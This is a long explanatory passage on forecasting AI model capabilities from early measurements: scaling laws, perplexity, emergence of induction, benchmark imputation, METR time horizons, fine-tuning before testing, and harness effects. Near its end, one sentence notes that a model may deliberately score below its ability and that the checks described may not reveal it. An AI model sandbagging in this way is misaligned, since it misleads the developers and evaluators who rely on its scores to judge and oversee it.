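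The 39% is therefore not a general success rate for scaling laws. Some irregular tasks might look regular with a wider range of models, and Lourie and colleagues think better methods may solve some of the problems. But a developer who finds a straight line in someone else's study still has to check whether it appears with their own models, training text and version of the test.

### Why small models need so much tuning

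Before training a model, a developer chooses its *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move after each batch of text. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that badly chosen settings are the main reason scaling laws seem to fail in small models. They fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on models of up to 268 million. They found no usable curve with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. With 64, the curve was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

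Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within a fixed margin of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four random tries, the chance of finding at least one is about 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. A study that tries only a few combinations will therefore underestimate small models more than large ones, which distorts the curve. Spearman's correction for unreliable tests would not help, because it assumes random errors, and these errors all raise the loss.

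The extra tuning is practical because small models need so little compute. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Tuning did not make distant forecasts reliable, however. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out because their estimates of E differed. Uncertainty about E also affected a comparison of two designs for the *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. The designs differ in where they place a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. The "pre-norm" design did better at the sizes tested. If each design had its own E, the fitted curves implied that "post-norm" would eventually do better at larger sizes, but if they shared the same E, pre-norm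 stayed ahead. Lourie and colleagues recommended pre-norm, partly because it was easier to tune, and relied on the results near the data rather than the distant forecast.

They also restrict the method to models trained on the same data. Such models tend to have equal abilities when their losses are equal, so loss is a reasonable substitute for a whole set of tests. Models trained on different data can have equal loss but different abilities, as the comparison of C4 and RedPajama suggests.

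### Choosing between models of the same size

A developer who has decided on a model's size still has to choose how to train it. The candidate models may then have fairly similar losses, and the differences between them no longer come from size.

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether perplexity could predict which candidate model would perform better after fine-tuning. They continued pre-training a one-billion-parameter model in 50 ways, varying the mixture of text, the learning rate and the training task. The task was next-word prediction, filling gaps in a passage, or a combination of tasks. They then fine-tuned each version on common-sense questions, questions with a retrieved document to consult, and questions to answer from memory.

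For each pair of the 50 models (50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs), Zeng and colleagues checked whether the model that looked better before fine-tuning scored higher afterwards. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Measure before fine-tuning | Common sense | With a document | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the next word | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity when filling gaps | 70% | 62% | 61% |
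| Score on questions with a document, after a few examples in the prompt | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Choosing the model with the lower ordinary perplexity identified the better of two models only about one-third of the time, which is worse than chance. Yet earlier studies that Zeng and colleagues cite found that larger models generally had both lower perplexity and better results after fine-tuning.

Under the formula for range restriction, a narrower range moves a correlation towards zero but does not by itself change its sign. The sign changes only if something else pushes the early and late results in opposite directions and the restriction removes the larger differences that had outweighed this effect.

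An invented example with two sizes of model shows how this can happen.

| Model | Perplexity before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Small, next-word training | 12 | 60 |
| Small, gap-filling training | 13 | 63 |
| Large, next-word training | 8 | 75 |
| Large, gap-filling training | 9 | 78 |

Perplexity and score correlate at −.90 across all four models, and in all four pairs that differ in size, the model with the lower perplexity scores higher. But in both pairs of same-size models, the model with the lower perplexity scores lower, because gap-filling makes perplexity slightly worse and the final score slightly better.

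The results from Zeng and colleagues fit this explanation. On the standard mixture of text, the five versions trained only on next-word prediction had perplexities of 2.5 to 2.6 and averaged 70.6 on the common-sense questions after fine-tuning. The five trained only on gap-filling had worse perplexities, 2.6 to 3.3, but averaged 73.7. The training task is probably not the whole explanation, because among the gap-filling versions, higher learning rates mostly went with both worse perplexity and better final scores.

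The next-word versions were trained on exactly what ordinary perplexity measures, much as the girl's tutor coached her on the early test. Their early scores therefore made them look better than their final results did. A developer comparing candidates all trained on next-word prediction, the dominant method, would have less reason to expect such a large reversal.

Combining the early measures improved the predictions. Zeng and colleagues trained a program on comparisons between some of the models and tested it on pairs of the others, where it picked the better model about 73% to 75% of the time. It did little better than chance when the two models finished close together, but it was right about 90% of the time for the fifth of pairs that finished furthest apart. This makes the program more useful for discarding weak candidates than for choosing between two good ones. Zeng and colleagues tested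 only models with one billion parameters and measured them at the end of pre-training, so their results do not show how well measurements from a tenth of the way through would predict later performance.

### Forecasting when an ability will appear

Some abilities develop suddenly during training. To predict when this will happen, a forecaster needs a sign that appears well before the change.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied one such ability, *induction*. If a passage contains an unusual name followed by a particular word, a model with this ability predicts the same word when the name appears again. Before a model can do this, it usually develops a part of its network that looks back at the previous word. Howe's predictor was the appearance of that part, and the criterion was the training step at which induction appeared.

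He trained 30 very small two-layer models on an artificial language, differing only in the random numbers used to start and guide their training. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The order in which the models developed the early sign almost perfectly matched the order in which they developed induction (rank correlation .977). The sign came a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of the training up to that point.

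Watching for a drop in loss gave the same correlation of .977, but only 50 steps of warning, when the change was already under way. A correlation shows only how well a measure sorts the runs into early and late, so a forecaster also has to report how far ahead the measure is available.

Howe then fixed his forecasting rule before training new models. He predicted that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the early sign. The prediction was correct for all 10 models with a wider network and less repetition in their training text, and for 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language. The 300-step window was much narrower than the 1,750-step spread among the original 30 models.

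The rule failed under further changes. Halving either the learning rate or the amount of text in each training step more than doubled the gap between the early sign and induction. Howe found that the ratio between the two steps was steadier than the gap, with induction typically appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the sign appeared. He preregistered a new range of 1.11 to 1.36 times, and induction appeared within it in all five models he trained at another learning rate.

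He also built models that could not develop induction, to see whether the sign would appear anyway. It never appeared in the original language, but it appeared in all 10 of these models in a language where looking back at the previous word was useful for other reasons. These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early improvement in the model's behaviour.

These are unusually strict tests of a forecast, but they cover one ability in tiny models. Howe worked alone and recorded his predictions in his own public repository rather than with an independent registry. His method also requires knowing which internal change comes before the ability, which nobody knows for most abilities.

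### Predicting one benchmark from others

A finished model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so a developer may be able to run a few benchmarks and estimate the other scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, so 77% of the possible scores were missing.

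Their program, BenchPress, starts with how strong the model is on average and how easy the benchmark is, then adjusts the prediction using two patterns it finds in the whole table. After filling in the missing scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the main pattern followed general capability. Models that ranked higher on this pattern tended to score higher on all 133 benchmarks, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The other pattern separated kinds of work, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition mathematics and web searching towards the other.

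Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the program by hiding half of each model's known scores and having it predict them. The median error was 4.6 points, or 7.8% of the actual score. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the program ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also ran a harder test with 27 newer models. BenchPress predicted each model's scores using scores from models released earlier and a few from the new model itself. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score from the new model, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the error somewhat, because they count every known score as a prediction with no error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, the median of all 25 errors is only the third-smallest error among the 15 real predictions. The 4.6 points from the main test are a safer guide,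 since that test counted only hidden scores.

Predicting hidden scores with BenchPress is closer to concurrent validity than to a forecast of how a model will develop. The known and hidden scores describe the same finished model, as if a child had sat several tests in one week. It can save a developer the cost of running another benchmark, but the tests of BenchPress do not show whether a model that is weak at a checkpoint during training will still be weak when it is released.

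Benchmark scores also lose their value as predictors when a test becomes too easy. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an attempt to get more information from such tests by examining how models reached their correct answers. The researchers took questions that the best models of one half-year had all solved, had another language model compare pairs of correct solutions, and used its judgements to predict how well the next half-year's models would do on harder questions.

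For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the method's average squared error was 5.3 times smaller than a simple baseline's. But the baseline prediction for every new model was the average ability of the previous group, which is easy to beat when models are improving quickly. The method was also unreliable in earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested.

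The forecasts underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, which were trained in a new way to work through a problem before answering. The judge had only older models' solutions as a guide to how written working relates to ability. This is like using correlations from children in ordinary schools to forecast results in a new kind of school.

### Extending a trend over release dates

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures progress with a *time horizon*. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly involving software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A horizon of one hour means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour.

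METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a scale where each doubling takes up the same distance. The points lie close to a straight line, whose slope gives a doubling time. METR's original estimate in March 2025 was 207 days, or about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days for models released since 2024. The two estimates cover different periods and use different tasks, so the fall from 207 to 89 days does not by itself show that progress has sped up that much.

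| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time | A 5-hour horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Since 2019 | 207 days | 17 hours |
| Original | Since 2024 | 109 days | 51 hours |
| Revised | Since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| Revised | Since 2024 | 89 days | 86 hours |

The choice of period accounts for most of the difference. On both sets of tasks, the doubling time is roughly half as long for recent models. This is evidence that progress has really accelerated, although a trend line fitted to fewer years depends more on each model. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, notes that METR's first suggestion of a faster trend in 2024 was based on only six data points.

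The scores still depend on which tasks are used. On the revised tasks, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while that of the newer GPT-5 rose by 55%. The ratio between GPT-5's horizon and that of the lower-scoring GPT-4 version therefore grew by a factor of 3.6, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

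Newer measurements have not settled which rate to use. Leading models can already do nearly all of the revised tasks, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as it tests new models, puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Because of this ceiling effect, METR cannot reliably tell whether the trend among the strongest models is speeding up or slowing down until it has longer tasks.

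METR also corrected a modelling error in March 2026, and the correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. This has little effect on the trend, because cutting the final value by 20% after two years of growth would lengthen the 89-day doubling time to only about 93 days.

A model's release date is a proxy for everything that developers changed over the same years, including computing power, training text, post-training methods and harnesses, so it can't explain why models improved. The trend will continue only if the combined effect of these changes does. The LessWrong post predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on computing and can no longer grow so quickly from a small base. Someone who expects AI systems to speed up AI research could look at the same trend and predict a faster pace.

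METR's choice of tasks also limits what the forecast means. METR describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work and reports that AI agents do worse on messier ones, so a 16-hour horizon on these tasks does not mean that a model can do two days of an employee's ordinary work.

### Why related models are not independent cases

All four methods can seem to have more evidence behind them than they do, because many of the models are related. A developer may make several products from one base model, or reuse the same training text and post-training methods for years. If an unusual feature of that text raises two models' scores, the second model does not independently confirm the first. Psychologists have the same problem when they study children from one family, so the Swedish adoption researchers accounted for which participants were brothers.

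Zeng and colleagues made their 1,225 comparisons by pairing 50 models, all of which started as the same one-billion-parameter model. If one model happened to fine-tune badly, 49 pairs would be affected. Zeng and colleagues reduced this problem for their trained program by keeping some models out of its training entirely, rather than only some pairs. They still could not tell how well the program would work on models from a different starting point.

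Checkpoints are even more closely related. Lourie and colleagues used 200 checkpoints for one of the two studies they compared, but these came from only 25 combinations of model size and text collection (five of each). Each combination contributed eight points to the graph, one for each stage of training measured.

A rough calculation shows how much such links can matter. If a sample has n models in groups of m, and models in the same group resemble each other with a correlation of ρ, then for estimating an average the sample is worth about

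n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent models. The 84 models that Zeng and Papailiopoulos used came from 13 developers, or about 6.5 each. If ρ were .50, they would be worth about 22 independent models. With 84 independent cases, a correlation of .50 has a margin of error from about .32 to .65. With 22, it runs from about .10 to .76. The true value of ρ is unknown, and models from different developers may be related too if they trained on much of the same web text.

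Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed near-duplicate models and benchmarks because otherwise the program could almost copy one score from another. A stricter check would be to leave out every model from one developer and predict their scores from the other developers' models. METR may also skip some releases in its sample, so its trend does not necessarily include every leading model.

Models with different names and sizes are not necessarily independent evidence either. Howe examined five sets of checkpoints from Pythia, a family of public models, and found that induction appeared in all of them after about 2.1 billion words and word fragments of training. Because all five shared the settings that probably determine when induction appears, they are closer to one confirmation of that timing than to five.

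To learn how accurate forecasts usually remain when training methods change, researchers would need results from many such changes, and they have seen only a few. Dozens of reasoning models from early 2025, for example, would still be examples of a single change in how developers trained models.

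## Retraining and retesting AI models to check an early score

A low benchmark score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or only that it has had little practice with that kind of test. Telling these apart in a child takes months of teaching and a control group. A developer can train a copy of the model briefly, or test it in a different way, and compare the new score with the original. The meaning of a higher score depends on what the developer changed and what stayed the same.

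### Giving every model the same practice

One approach is to give all the models the same task training before comparing them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025; first released in July 2024) argues for this because developers can prepare a model for a kind of test without showing it the actual questions. A developer who knows that a popular benchmark is multiple-choice may add many multiple-choice questions from elsewhere to the training text, or pick the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores. Two models with the same knowledge can then score differently.

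Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, those trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same material, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 mathematics examples. The gap shrank to half a point on both tests. The older models gained far more from this fine-tuning, often starting from scores no better than guessing.

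Researchers cannot randomly assign a model's date, so newer models might have led for reasons other than task training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore took older models and fine-tuned a copy of each. The copies scored about 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, close to the newer models' lead. When both groups then received more task training, the differences fell to 0.6 points. These results do not prove that the newer models' lead came from task training, but they make it likely.

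A higher score after fine-tuning could mean that the training helped the model use what it already knew or that it taught the model something new. To find out which, the researchers changed the format of the test without retraining the models. MMLU normally gives the model four answers to choose from. In a *cloze* version, the model never sees the list, and the testing program checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, the newer models' lead on MMLU was only 0.8 points. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use the cloze format, the newer models had almost no lead in that format but led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple-choice.

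So the newer models were probably better at answering multiple-choice questions, not more knowledgeable. This does not explain the results on GSM8K, where a model has to work out a solution. The older models may well have learned some mathematics from 600,000 examples.

Equal practice also made forecasts from small models easier. Before fine-tuning, the older models stayed near chance on MMLU until they reached a certain level of computing power, then improved fairly suddenly. After 64,000 practice examples, the improvement began at roughly one-twentieth of that computing power. A straight line relating scores to the logarithm of computing power accounted for 95% of the variation, up from 63% before fine-tuning. Some of the sudden rises that make scaling laws unreliable may therefore come from small models' lack of practice with the test.

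### Rankings before and after practice

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using up to 50,000 of each benchmark's own training questions. They then tested each of the 1,464 fine-tuned models on its benchmark's test questions.

If practice had been distorting the scores, different benchmarks should rank the models more similarly once every model has practised. Zhang and colleagues measured this similarity with *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from .52 to .76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88% after it, on average. Tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

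Some models changed rank by a lot. The table shows ranks on Natural Questions, a set of questions with short factual answers, after Zhang and colleagues smoothed out changes that could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Rank of 61 without practice | Rank after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 1 |
| Yi-9B | 7 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 24 | 4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 40 | 10 |
| GPT-2, 335 million parameters | 49 | 57 |
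| Qwen1.5-14B | 50 | 14 |

Without practice, Qwen1.5-14B ranked just below a GPT-2 model with about one-fortieth as many parameters. It probably ranked so low because it often gave answers in a form that the scoring program did not accept, rather than because it had learned fewer facts.

For base models, Zhang and colleagues could also forecast the ranking after practice from perplexity before it, with an average tau of .78. In contrast, Zeng and colleagues compared models of one size and found that the model with lower perplexity usually did worse after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues' models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so much of the agreement between perplexity and later ranking probably comes from large models beating small ones. That is little help to a developer choosing between similar candidates.

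The agreement may also be slightly overstated, because Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had gone wrong, for example because more than a fifth of the models did not improve. A ranking after fine-tuning shows which model would do best once adapted to the task. For a company that plans to use a model as it comes, the score without fine-tuning is more relevant.

### Practice without a set of training questions

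Giving every model the same practice requires suitable material, and the choice of material can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on the collection.

Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and needs only one question with a known answer. Training starts with that question, which mainly teaches the model the format, and continues on the benchmark's questions without their answers. The model generates several answers to each question, and the algorithm treats the most common one as correct and reinforces whatever led to it. Changing the first question changed MATH500 scores by less than 1%. Like ordinary fine-tuning, the method made the rankings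 on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agree much more closely.

Training a model on test questions, even without the answers, could improve its score on those questions alone. Wang and Heckel checked for this by training models on half of the MATH500 questions and testing them on the other half. The models did almost as well on the unseen half, so they had not merely settled on answers to the questions they trained on.

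Developers have released many versions of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B post-trained for mathematical reasoning. In published results, these versions scored on average 27 points higher than the base model. The gap almost vanished after Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same practice. They concluded that much of the reported improvement came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

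That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The base model's practice was reinforcement learning on mathematics, much like the training many of the other versions had already received. If such training really improves reasoning, the base model would catch up too. Some of the original gap may also come from differences in how research groups ran the tests. The result does show that the base model's low score was a poor guide to what it could do after a little training.

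The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are trained on solutions written by a stronger model, still scored higher than the others after all the models had equal practice. Some kinds of post-training therefore improve a model more than brief practice can.

### Light fine-tuning of checkpoints

During a training run, a developer has to decide whether more training is worth the money. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026, *No Second Run*) faced this decision while training 801-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, on 11.8 trillion words and word fragments over three months. They could afford only one full run, and they wanted to know each checkpoint's *headroom*, or how much post-training could still raise its score.

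They estimated this by copying checkpoints and fine-tuning each copy on the same 6.3 billion word fragments of mathematics, science, code and instruction-following examples, about 0.05% of the amount used in pre-training. They kept the fine-tuning the same within each group of checkpoints, so a higher score for a later copy suggests that the extra pre-training made the model a better starting point for fine-tuning. The table shows the last six checkpoints they tested from the first stage of pre-training.

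| Training step | Base score | Score after light fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 123,000 | 60.96 | 65.34 |
| 138,000 | 60.94 | 65.98 |
| 159,000 | 61.41 | 66.22 |
| 180,000 | 61.31 | 65.98 |
| 195,000 | 60.92 | 66.61 |
| 210,000 | 60.76 | 66.83 |

The two columns average different sets of benchmarks, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of fine-tuning. Only the changes within each column are informative. Between steps 159,000 and 210,000, the base score fell from 61.41 to 60.76 while the fine-tuned score rose from 66.22 to 66.83. A developer who looked only at the base score might have stopped training.

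Those two checkpoints alone are weak evidence, because Cai and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint only once at each setting and did not measure how much scores vary between repeat runs. In both columns of the table, scores scatter around a straight-line trend with an SD of about a quarter of a point, which gives a rough estimate of that variation. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of nearly 0.4, so changes of 0.61 and 0.65 would each occur by chance about one time in six. The two checkpoints are also extremes. Step 159,000 had the highest base score in the first stage and step 210,000 had the highest fine-tuned score, so some of the contrast is probably luck.

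The trend across all six checkpoints is more convincing. A rise as steady as that in the fine-tuned scores would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, while the base scores show no clear trend. Later in the run, between steps 243,000 and 345,000, the fine-tuned score rose by 2.39 points and the base score by 0.62. It therefore seems safe to say that the model was still gaining headroom when its base score had nearly stopped rising, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that headroom grew while the base score truly fell.

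Checkpoint rankings show a similar pattern. Base and fine-tuned scores had a rank correlation of .80 among 13 checkpoints from the first stage and .44 among 10 later ones. With so few checkpoints, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.3 to .85. The later base scores also covered less than half the range of the earlier ones, so range restriction may explain part of the difference. The correlation is also lower over a narrow range within the first stage, at about −.55 across the six checkpoints in the table, whose base scores are all within 0.65 points of each other. A base score can therefore distinguish an early checkpoint from a much later one but may not help to choose between neighbours.

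Scores after light fine-tuning are also only predictors of later performance. Cai and colleagues released 801-30B as a base model and left full post-training for later, so they could not check whether the checkpoints that did best after fine-tuning on 6.3 billion word fragments would also do best after full post-training with reinforcement learning.

### How quickly a model learns

A single score after fine-tuning does not show whether the model would keep improving with more of it. Cai and colleagues therefore also measured what they call *learning aptitude*, by testing a model repeatedly during fine-tuning and fitting the line

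score after N steps = b + k × log₁₀(N ÷ N₀)

Here N₀ is the step of the first test, b is the fitted score at that step, and k is the points gained with each tenfold increase in fine-tuning. A model with a low b and a high k scores lower at first but may later overtake the others.

An early comparison of 801-30B with Qwen3-30B, an older model of similar size, would have led to choosing the wrong model on BFCL, a test of using software tools. At step 55, 801-30B scored 31.3 and Qwen3 scored 40.0. But 801-30B gained 8.6 points per tenfold increase in training steps, while Qwen3 gained only 3.3. By step 3,485, 801-30B was ahead, with 48.7 to Qwen3's 46.3.

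The fitted slopes gave only a rough estimate of when 801-30B would catch up. Starting from the two scores at step 55, they imply that it would do so near step 2,400, but it was ahead from step 697 onwards. The scores did not follow the straight lines very closely, so extending the lines well beyond the data carries the same risk as extrapolating a scaling law.

On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, 801-30B started ahead and gained 9.2 points per tenfold increase, compared with 5.0 for Qwen3. Part of the difference in slope may be a floor effect, because Qwen3 scored zero on the first three tests, which would hide any progress it made there. A model's "aptitude" may also reflect earlier training rather than inborn talent, since Cai and colleagues had included records of AI agents solving software tasks in the last stage of 801-30B's pre-training. If a model fails to improve,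 the training may have contained nothing that transfers to the test, as *GDPevo* (2026) notes of agents that learn business tasks.

### Predicting the end point and predicting the gain

In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) tested how well developers can predict what post-training will improve before they pay for it. The study covers two small base models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, and 18 post-trained versions of them, most of which other groups had released. Its cases are individual problems rather than models. Duan took competition mathematics problems that the base model solved at least occasionally but in less than about 10% of attempts, and tried to predict which of them the post-trained versions would solve more often.

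To measure success rates precisely, Duan had the base models attempt most problems 256 times and each post-trained version attempt them 64 times. The gain on a problem is the rise in its success rate.

A weak forecast of these gains could have two causes. The predictor might be poor, or the gains might depend so much on the accidents of each training run that nothing could predict them. Duan separated the two with a *noise ceiling*, the highest correlation that any predictor could be expected to reach. The steps are:

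1. Split the training runs on one base model into two halves, and average the gain on each problem within each half.
2. Correlate the two sets of averages across problems, and repeat this for every possible split to get an average correlation, r.
3. Estimate the reliability of the average over all the runs, which for two equal halves is R = 2r ÷ (1 + r).
4. Take the square root of R.

If r is .68, R is .81 and the ceiling is its square root, .90. The square root appears for the same reason as in Spearman's correction for measurement error. Even a perfect predictor of what the runs have in common cannot predict the noise in their average.

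For runs that did not descend from one another, the ceilings were .89 and .90. Different groups using different methods had therefore improved performance on much the same problems, and a good enough predictor could in principle have identified those problems. This applies to the average of many runs, but in a single run only 28% to 36% of the variation in gains was shared with the other runs, and most of the rest was specific to that run.

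Duan then tried signals available before training, such as the base model's success rate, the probability it gave to a correct solution written by another model, and the success rate of a larger model. A signal's share of the *explainable variance* is its squared correlation with the gains, divided by R.

| | First base model | Second base model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise ceiling on the problems used | .95 | .91 |
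| Correlation of gain with base model's success rate | .19 | .29 |
| Correlation of gain with larger model's success rate | .52 | .45 |
| Share of explainable variance in gains, best signal or combination | .30 | .24 |
| Share of explainable variance in final accuracy | .54 | .58 |

The early signals were about twice as good at predicting how often the trained models would solve a problem as at predicting how much training would help. This is because final accuracy equals starting accuracy plus the gain, and the starting accuracy is already known. If starting accuracy and gain vary equally across problems and are unrelated, starting accuracy correlates .71 with final accuracy but gives no information about the gain. A correlation of .71 with final accuracy therefore doesn't show that a forecaster can predict the effect of training.

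Results for the first base model are close to this. Among rarely solved problems, the base success rate correlated .57 with final accuracy and only .14 with the gain. (The .14 differs from the figure in the table because it includes more problems.) Among problems that the base model solved more than half the time, the base success rate correlated .90 with final accuracy and −.79 with the gain. The correlation with the gain is strongly negative because a problem that the model solves 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points.

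The results of other training runs predicted gains better than the early signals did. Duan used the gains of one existing post-trained version to predict those of an unrelated one. The correlations averaged .52 for the first base model and .34 for the second, compared with .33 and .17 for all the early signals combined. Some of this agreement was artificial because every gain subtracts the same estimate of the base model's success rate. If the base model scored low on a problem by chance, every version appears to have improved on it. When Duan estimated that rate from separate attempts for each version, the correlations fell to .37 and .28, still above those for the best single signals.

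This knowledge did not transfer well from one base model to the other. On problems that both could sometimes solve, the two models' gains correlated at only .25. An AI program's labels for each problem's topic, number of steps and other features also explained almost none of the variation in gains. So which problems training will fix seems to depend on the base model, and the best way to predict this is to look at earlier training runs on the same model. The study covers only small models and competition mathematics, and a developer with a new base model has no earlier runs to consult.

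### Changing the test instead of the model

A developer can also change the prompt or the scoring without changing the model. Cai and colleagues tested base checkpoints in several ways, such as with and without worked examples in the prompt, and used the highest score on each benchmark. The method that gave the highest score changed during training, at least on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Using only one method could therefore make a checkpoint look worse than its neighbours just because that checkpoint suited a different prompt.

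Taking the best score makes sense when the aim is to find out what a model can do, because the model has not changed between tries and a higher score cannot come from new learning. But it favours lucky results. If three versions of a test are equally hard and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of the three will be about 0.85 points too high on average. So a comparison is fair only if every model gets the same number of tries.

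Harnesses can make a much larger difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games that a model must work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reported both scores on the same day, so the model had no time to improve between them.

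The main difference was memory. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter run scored higher and cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect from keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

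The 37-point difference shows that Astra could score higher than 62.7%. Because the adapter changed both features, the difference doesn't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show that they would help as much with other kinds of work.

Mixing the two harnesses produces misleading comparisons. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. A trend fitted to such scores needs to use the same harness throughout, or better software around the model will look like progress in the model itself. For forecasting how well Astra will work in a product with the same memory features as the Provider Adapter, though, the score from that harness is probably the more relevant predictor.

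A model may also score below its ability deliberately, and none of these checks is certain to reveal it.

### Where the comparison with children fails

Researchers can easily observe the same model under two conditions by copying it, while a nursery trial gives only an average effect for a group. Cai and colleagues, for example, could fine-tune a copy of a checkpoint while the original continued pre-training.

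Models are also easier to test repeatedly than children, who would learn the questions and get bored if they sat the same test 256 times. A model starts afresh each time unless someone trains it or saves its earlier work, so researchers can reduce measurement error almost as far as their budget allows. In Duan's study, the limited number of attempts accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in a single run's gains.

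Cost restricts this advantage to fairly small changes. Nobody ran the full training of 801-30B twice. The team made two shorter trial runs, and after one trillion word fragments of training, the average benchmark score was 47.8 in the first trial, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. But they changed the training text and the settings together each time, so they cannot say how much each change contributed. At full scale, developers often have to interpret comparisons in which several factors differ at once, much as researchers who study children do.

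A model's parameters stay the same until someone trains it again, so a gain from fine-tuning does not shrink merely because time passes. The yearly fadeout rates from the preschool trials therefore do not apply directly to models.

The more serious problem for forecasts is how much developers can change a model's training. Within a year or two, they can replace the training text, redesign the network, make it a hundred times larger, or add a new kind of reinforcement learning. Even after adoption, a child still learns in much the same way as other children. Breit and colleagues could pool decades of studies because children in one decade develop much like children in the next. If developers have since abandoned the methods used to train last year's models, even a high correlation among those models may not hold for the next ones.

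## Deciding whether a forecast is safe to act on

Someone who has to make a decision now may have only a correlation from children in ordinary schools, or from last year's AI models. Whether to rely on it depends on how far conditions will change and on how much harm a wrong forecast would do. It helps to work through the decision in this order:

1. State whether the claim is about rank, level or a ceiling.
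2. List the conditions that may change before the forecast date, such as a child's school or a model's training, tools and prompts.
3. Check whether the children or models in the validity study went through those changes.
4. If they did not, find an experiment that made the changes, or run one.
5. Weigh the cost of acting on a wrong forecast against the cost of ignoring a correct one.
6. Set a date for retesting, and name the events that would bring it forward.

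The three kinds of claim need different evidence. "She will be in the bottom fifth at twelve" is about rank, and a correlation can support it. "She will fail the reading test at twelve" is about level, so it also depends on how much the whole group improves. "She could not pass whatever anyone did" is about a ceiling, and a correlation can't support it because the claim covers conditions that no child in the study experienced.

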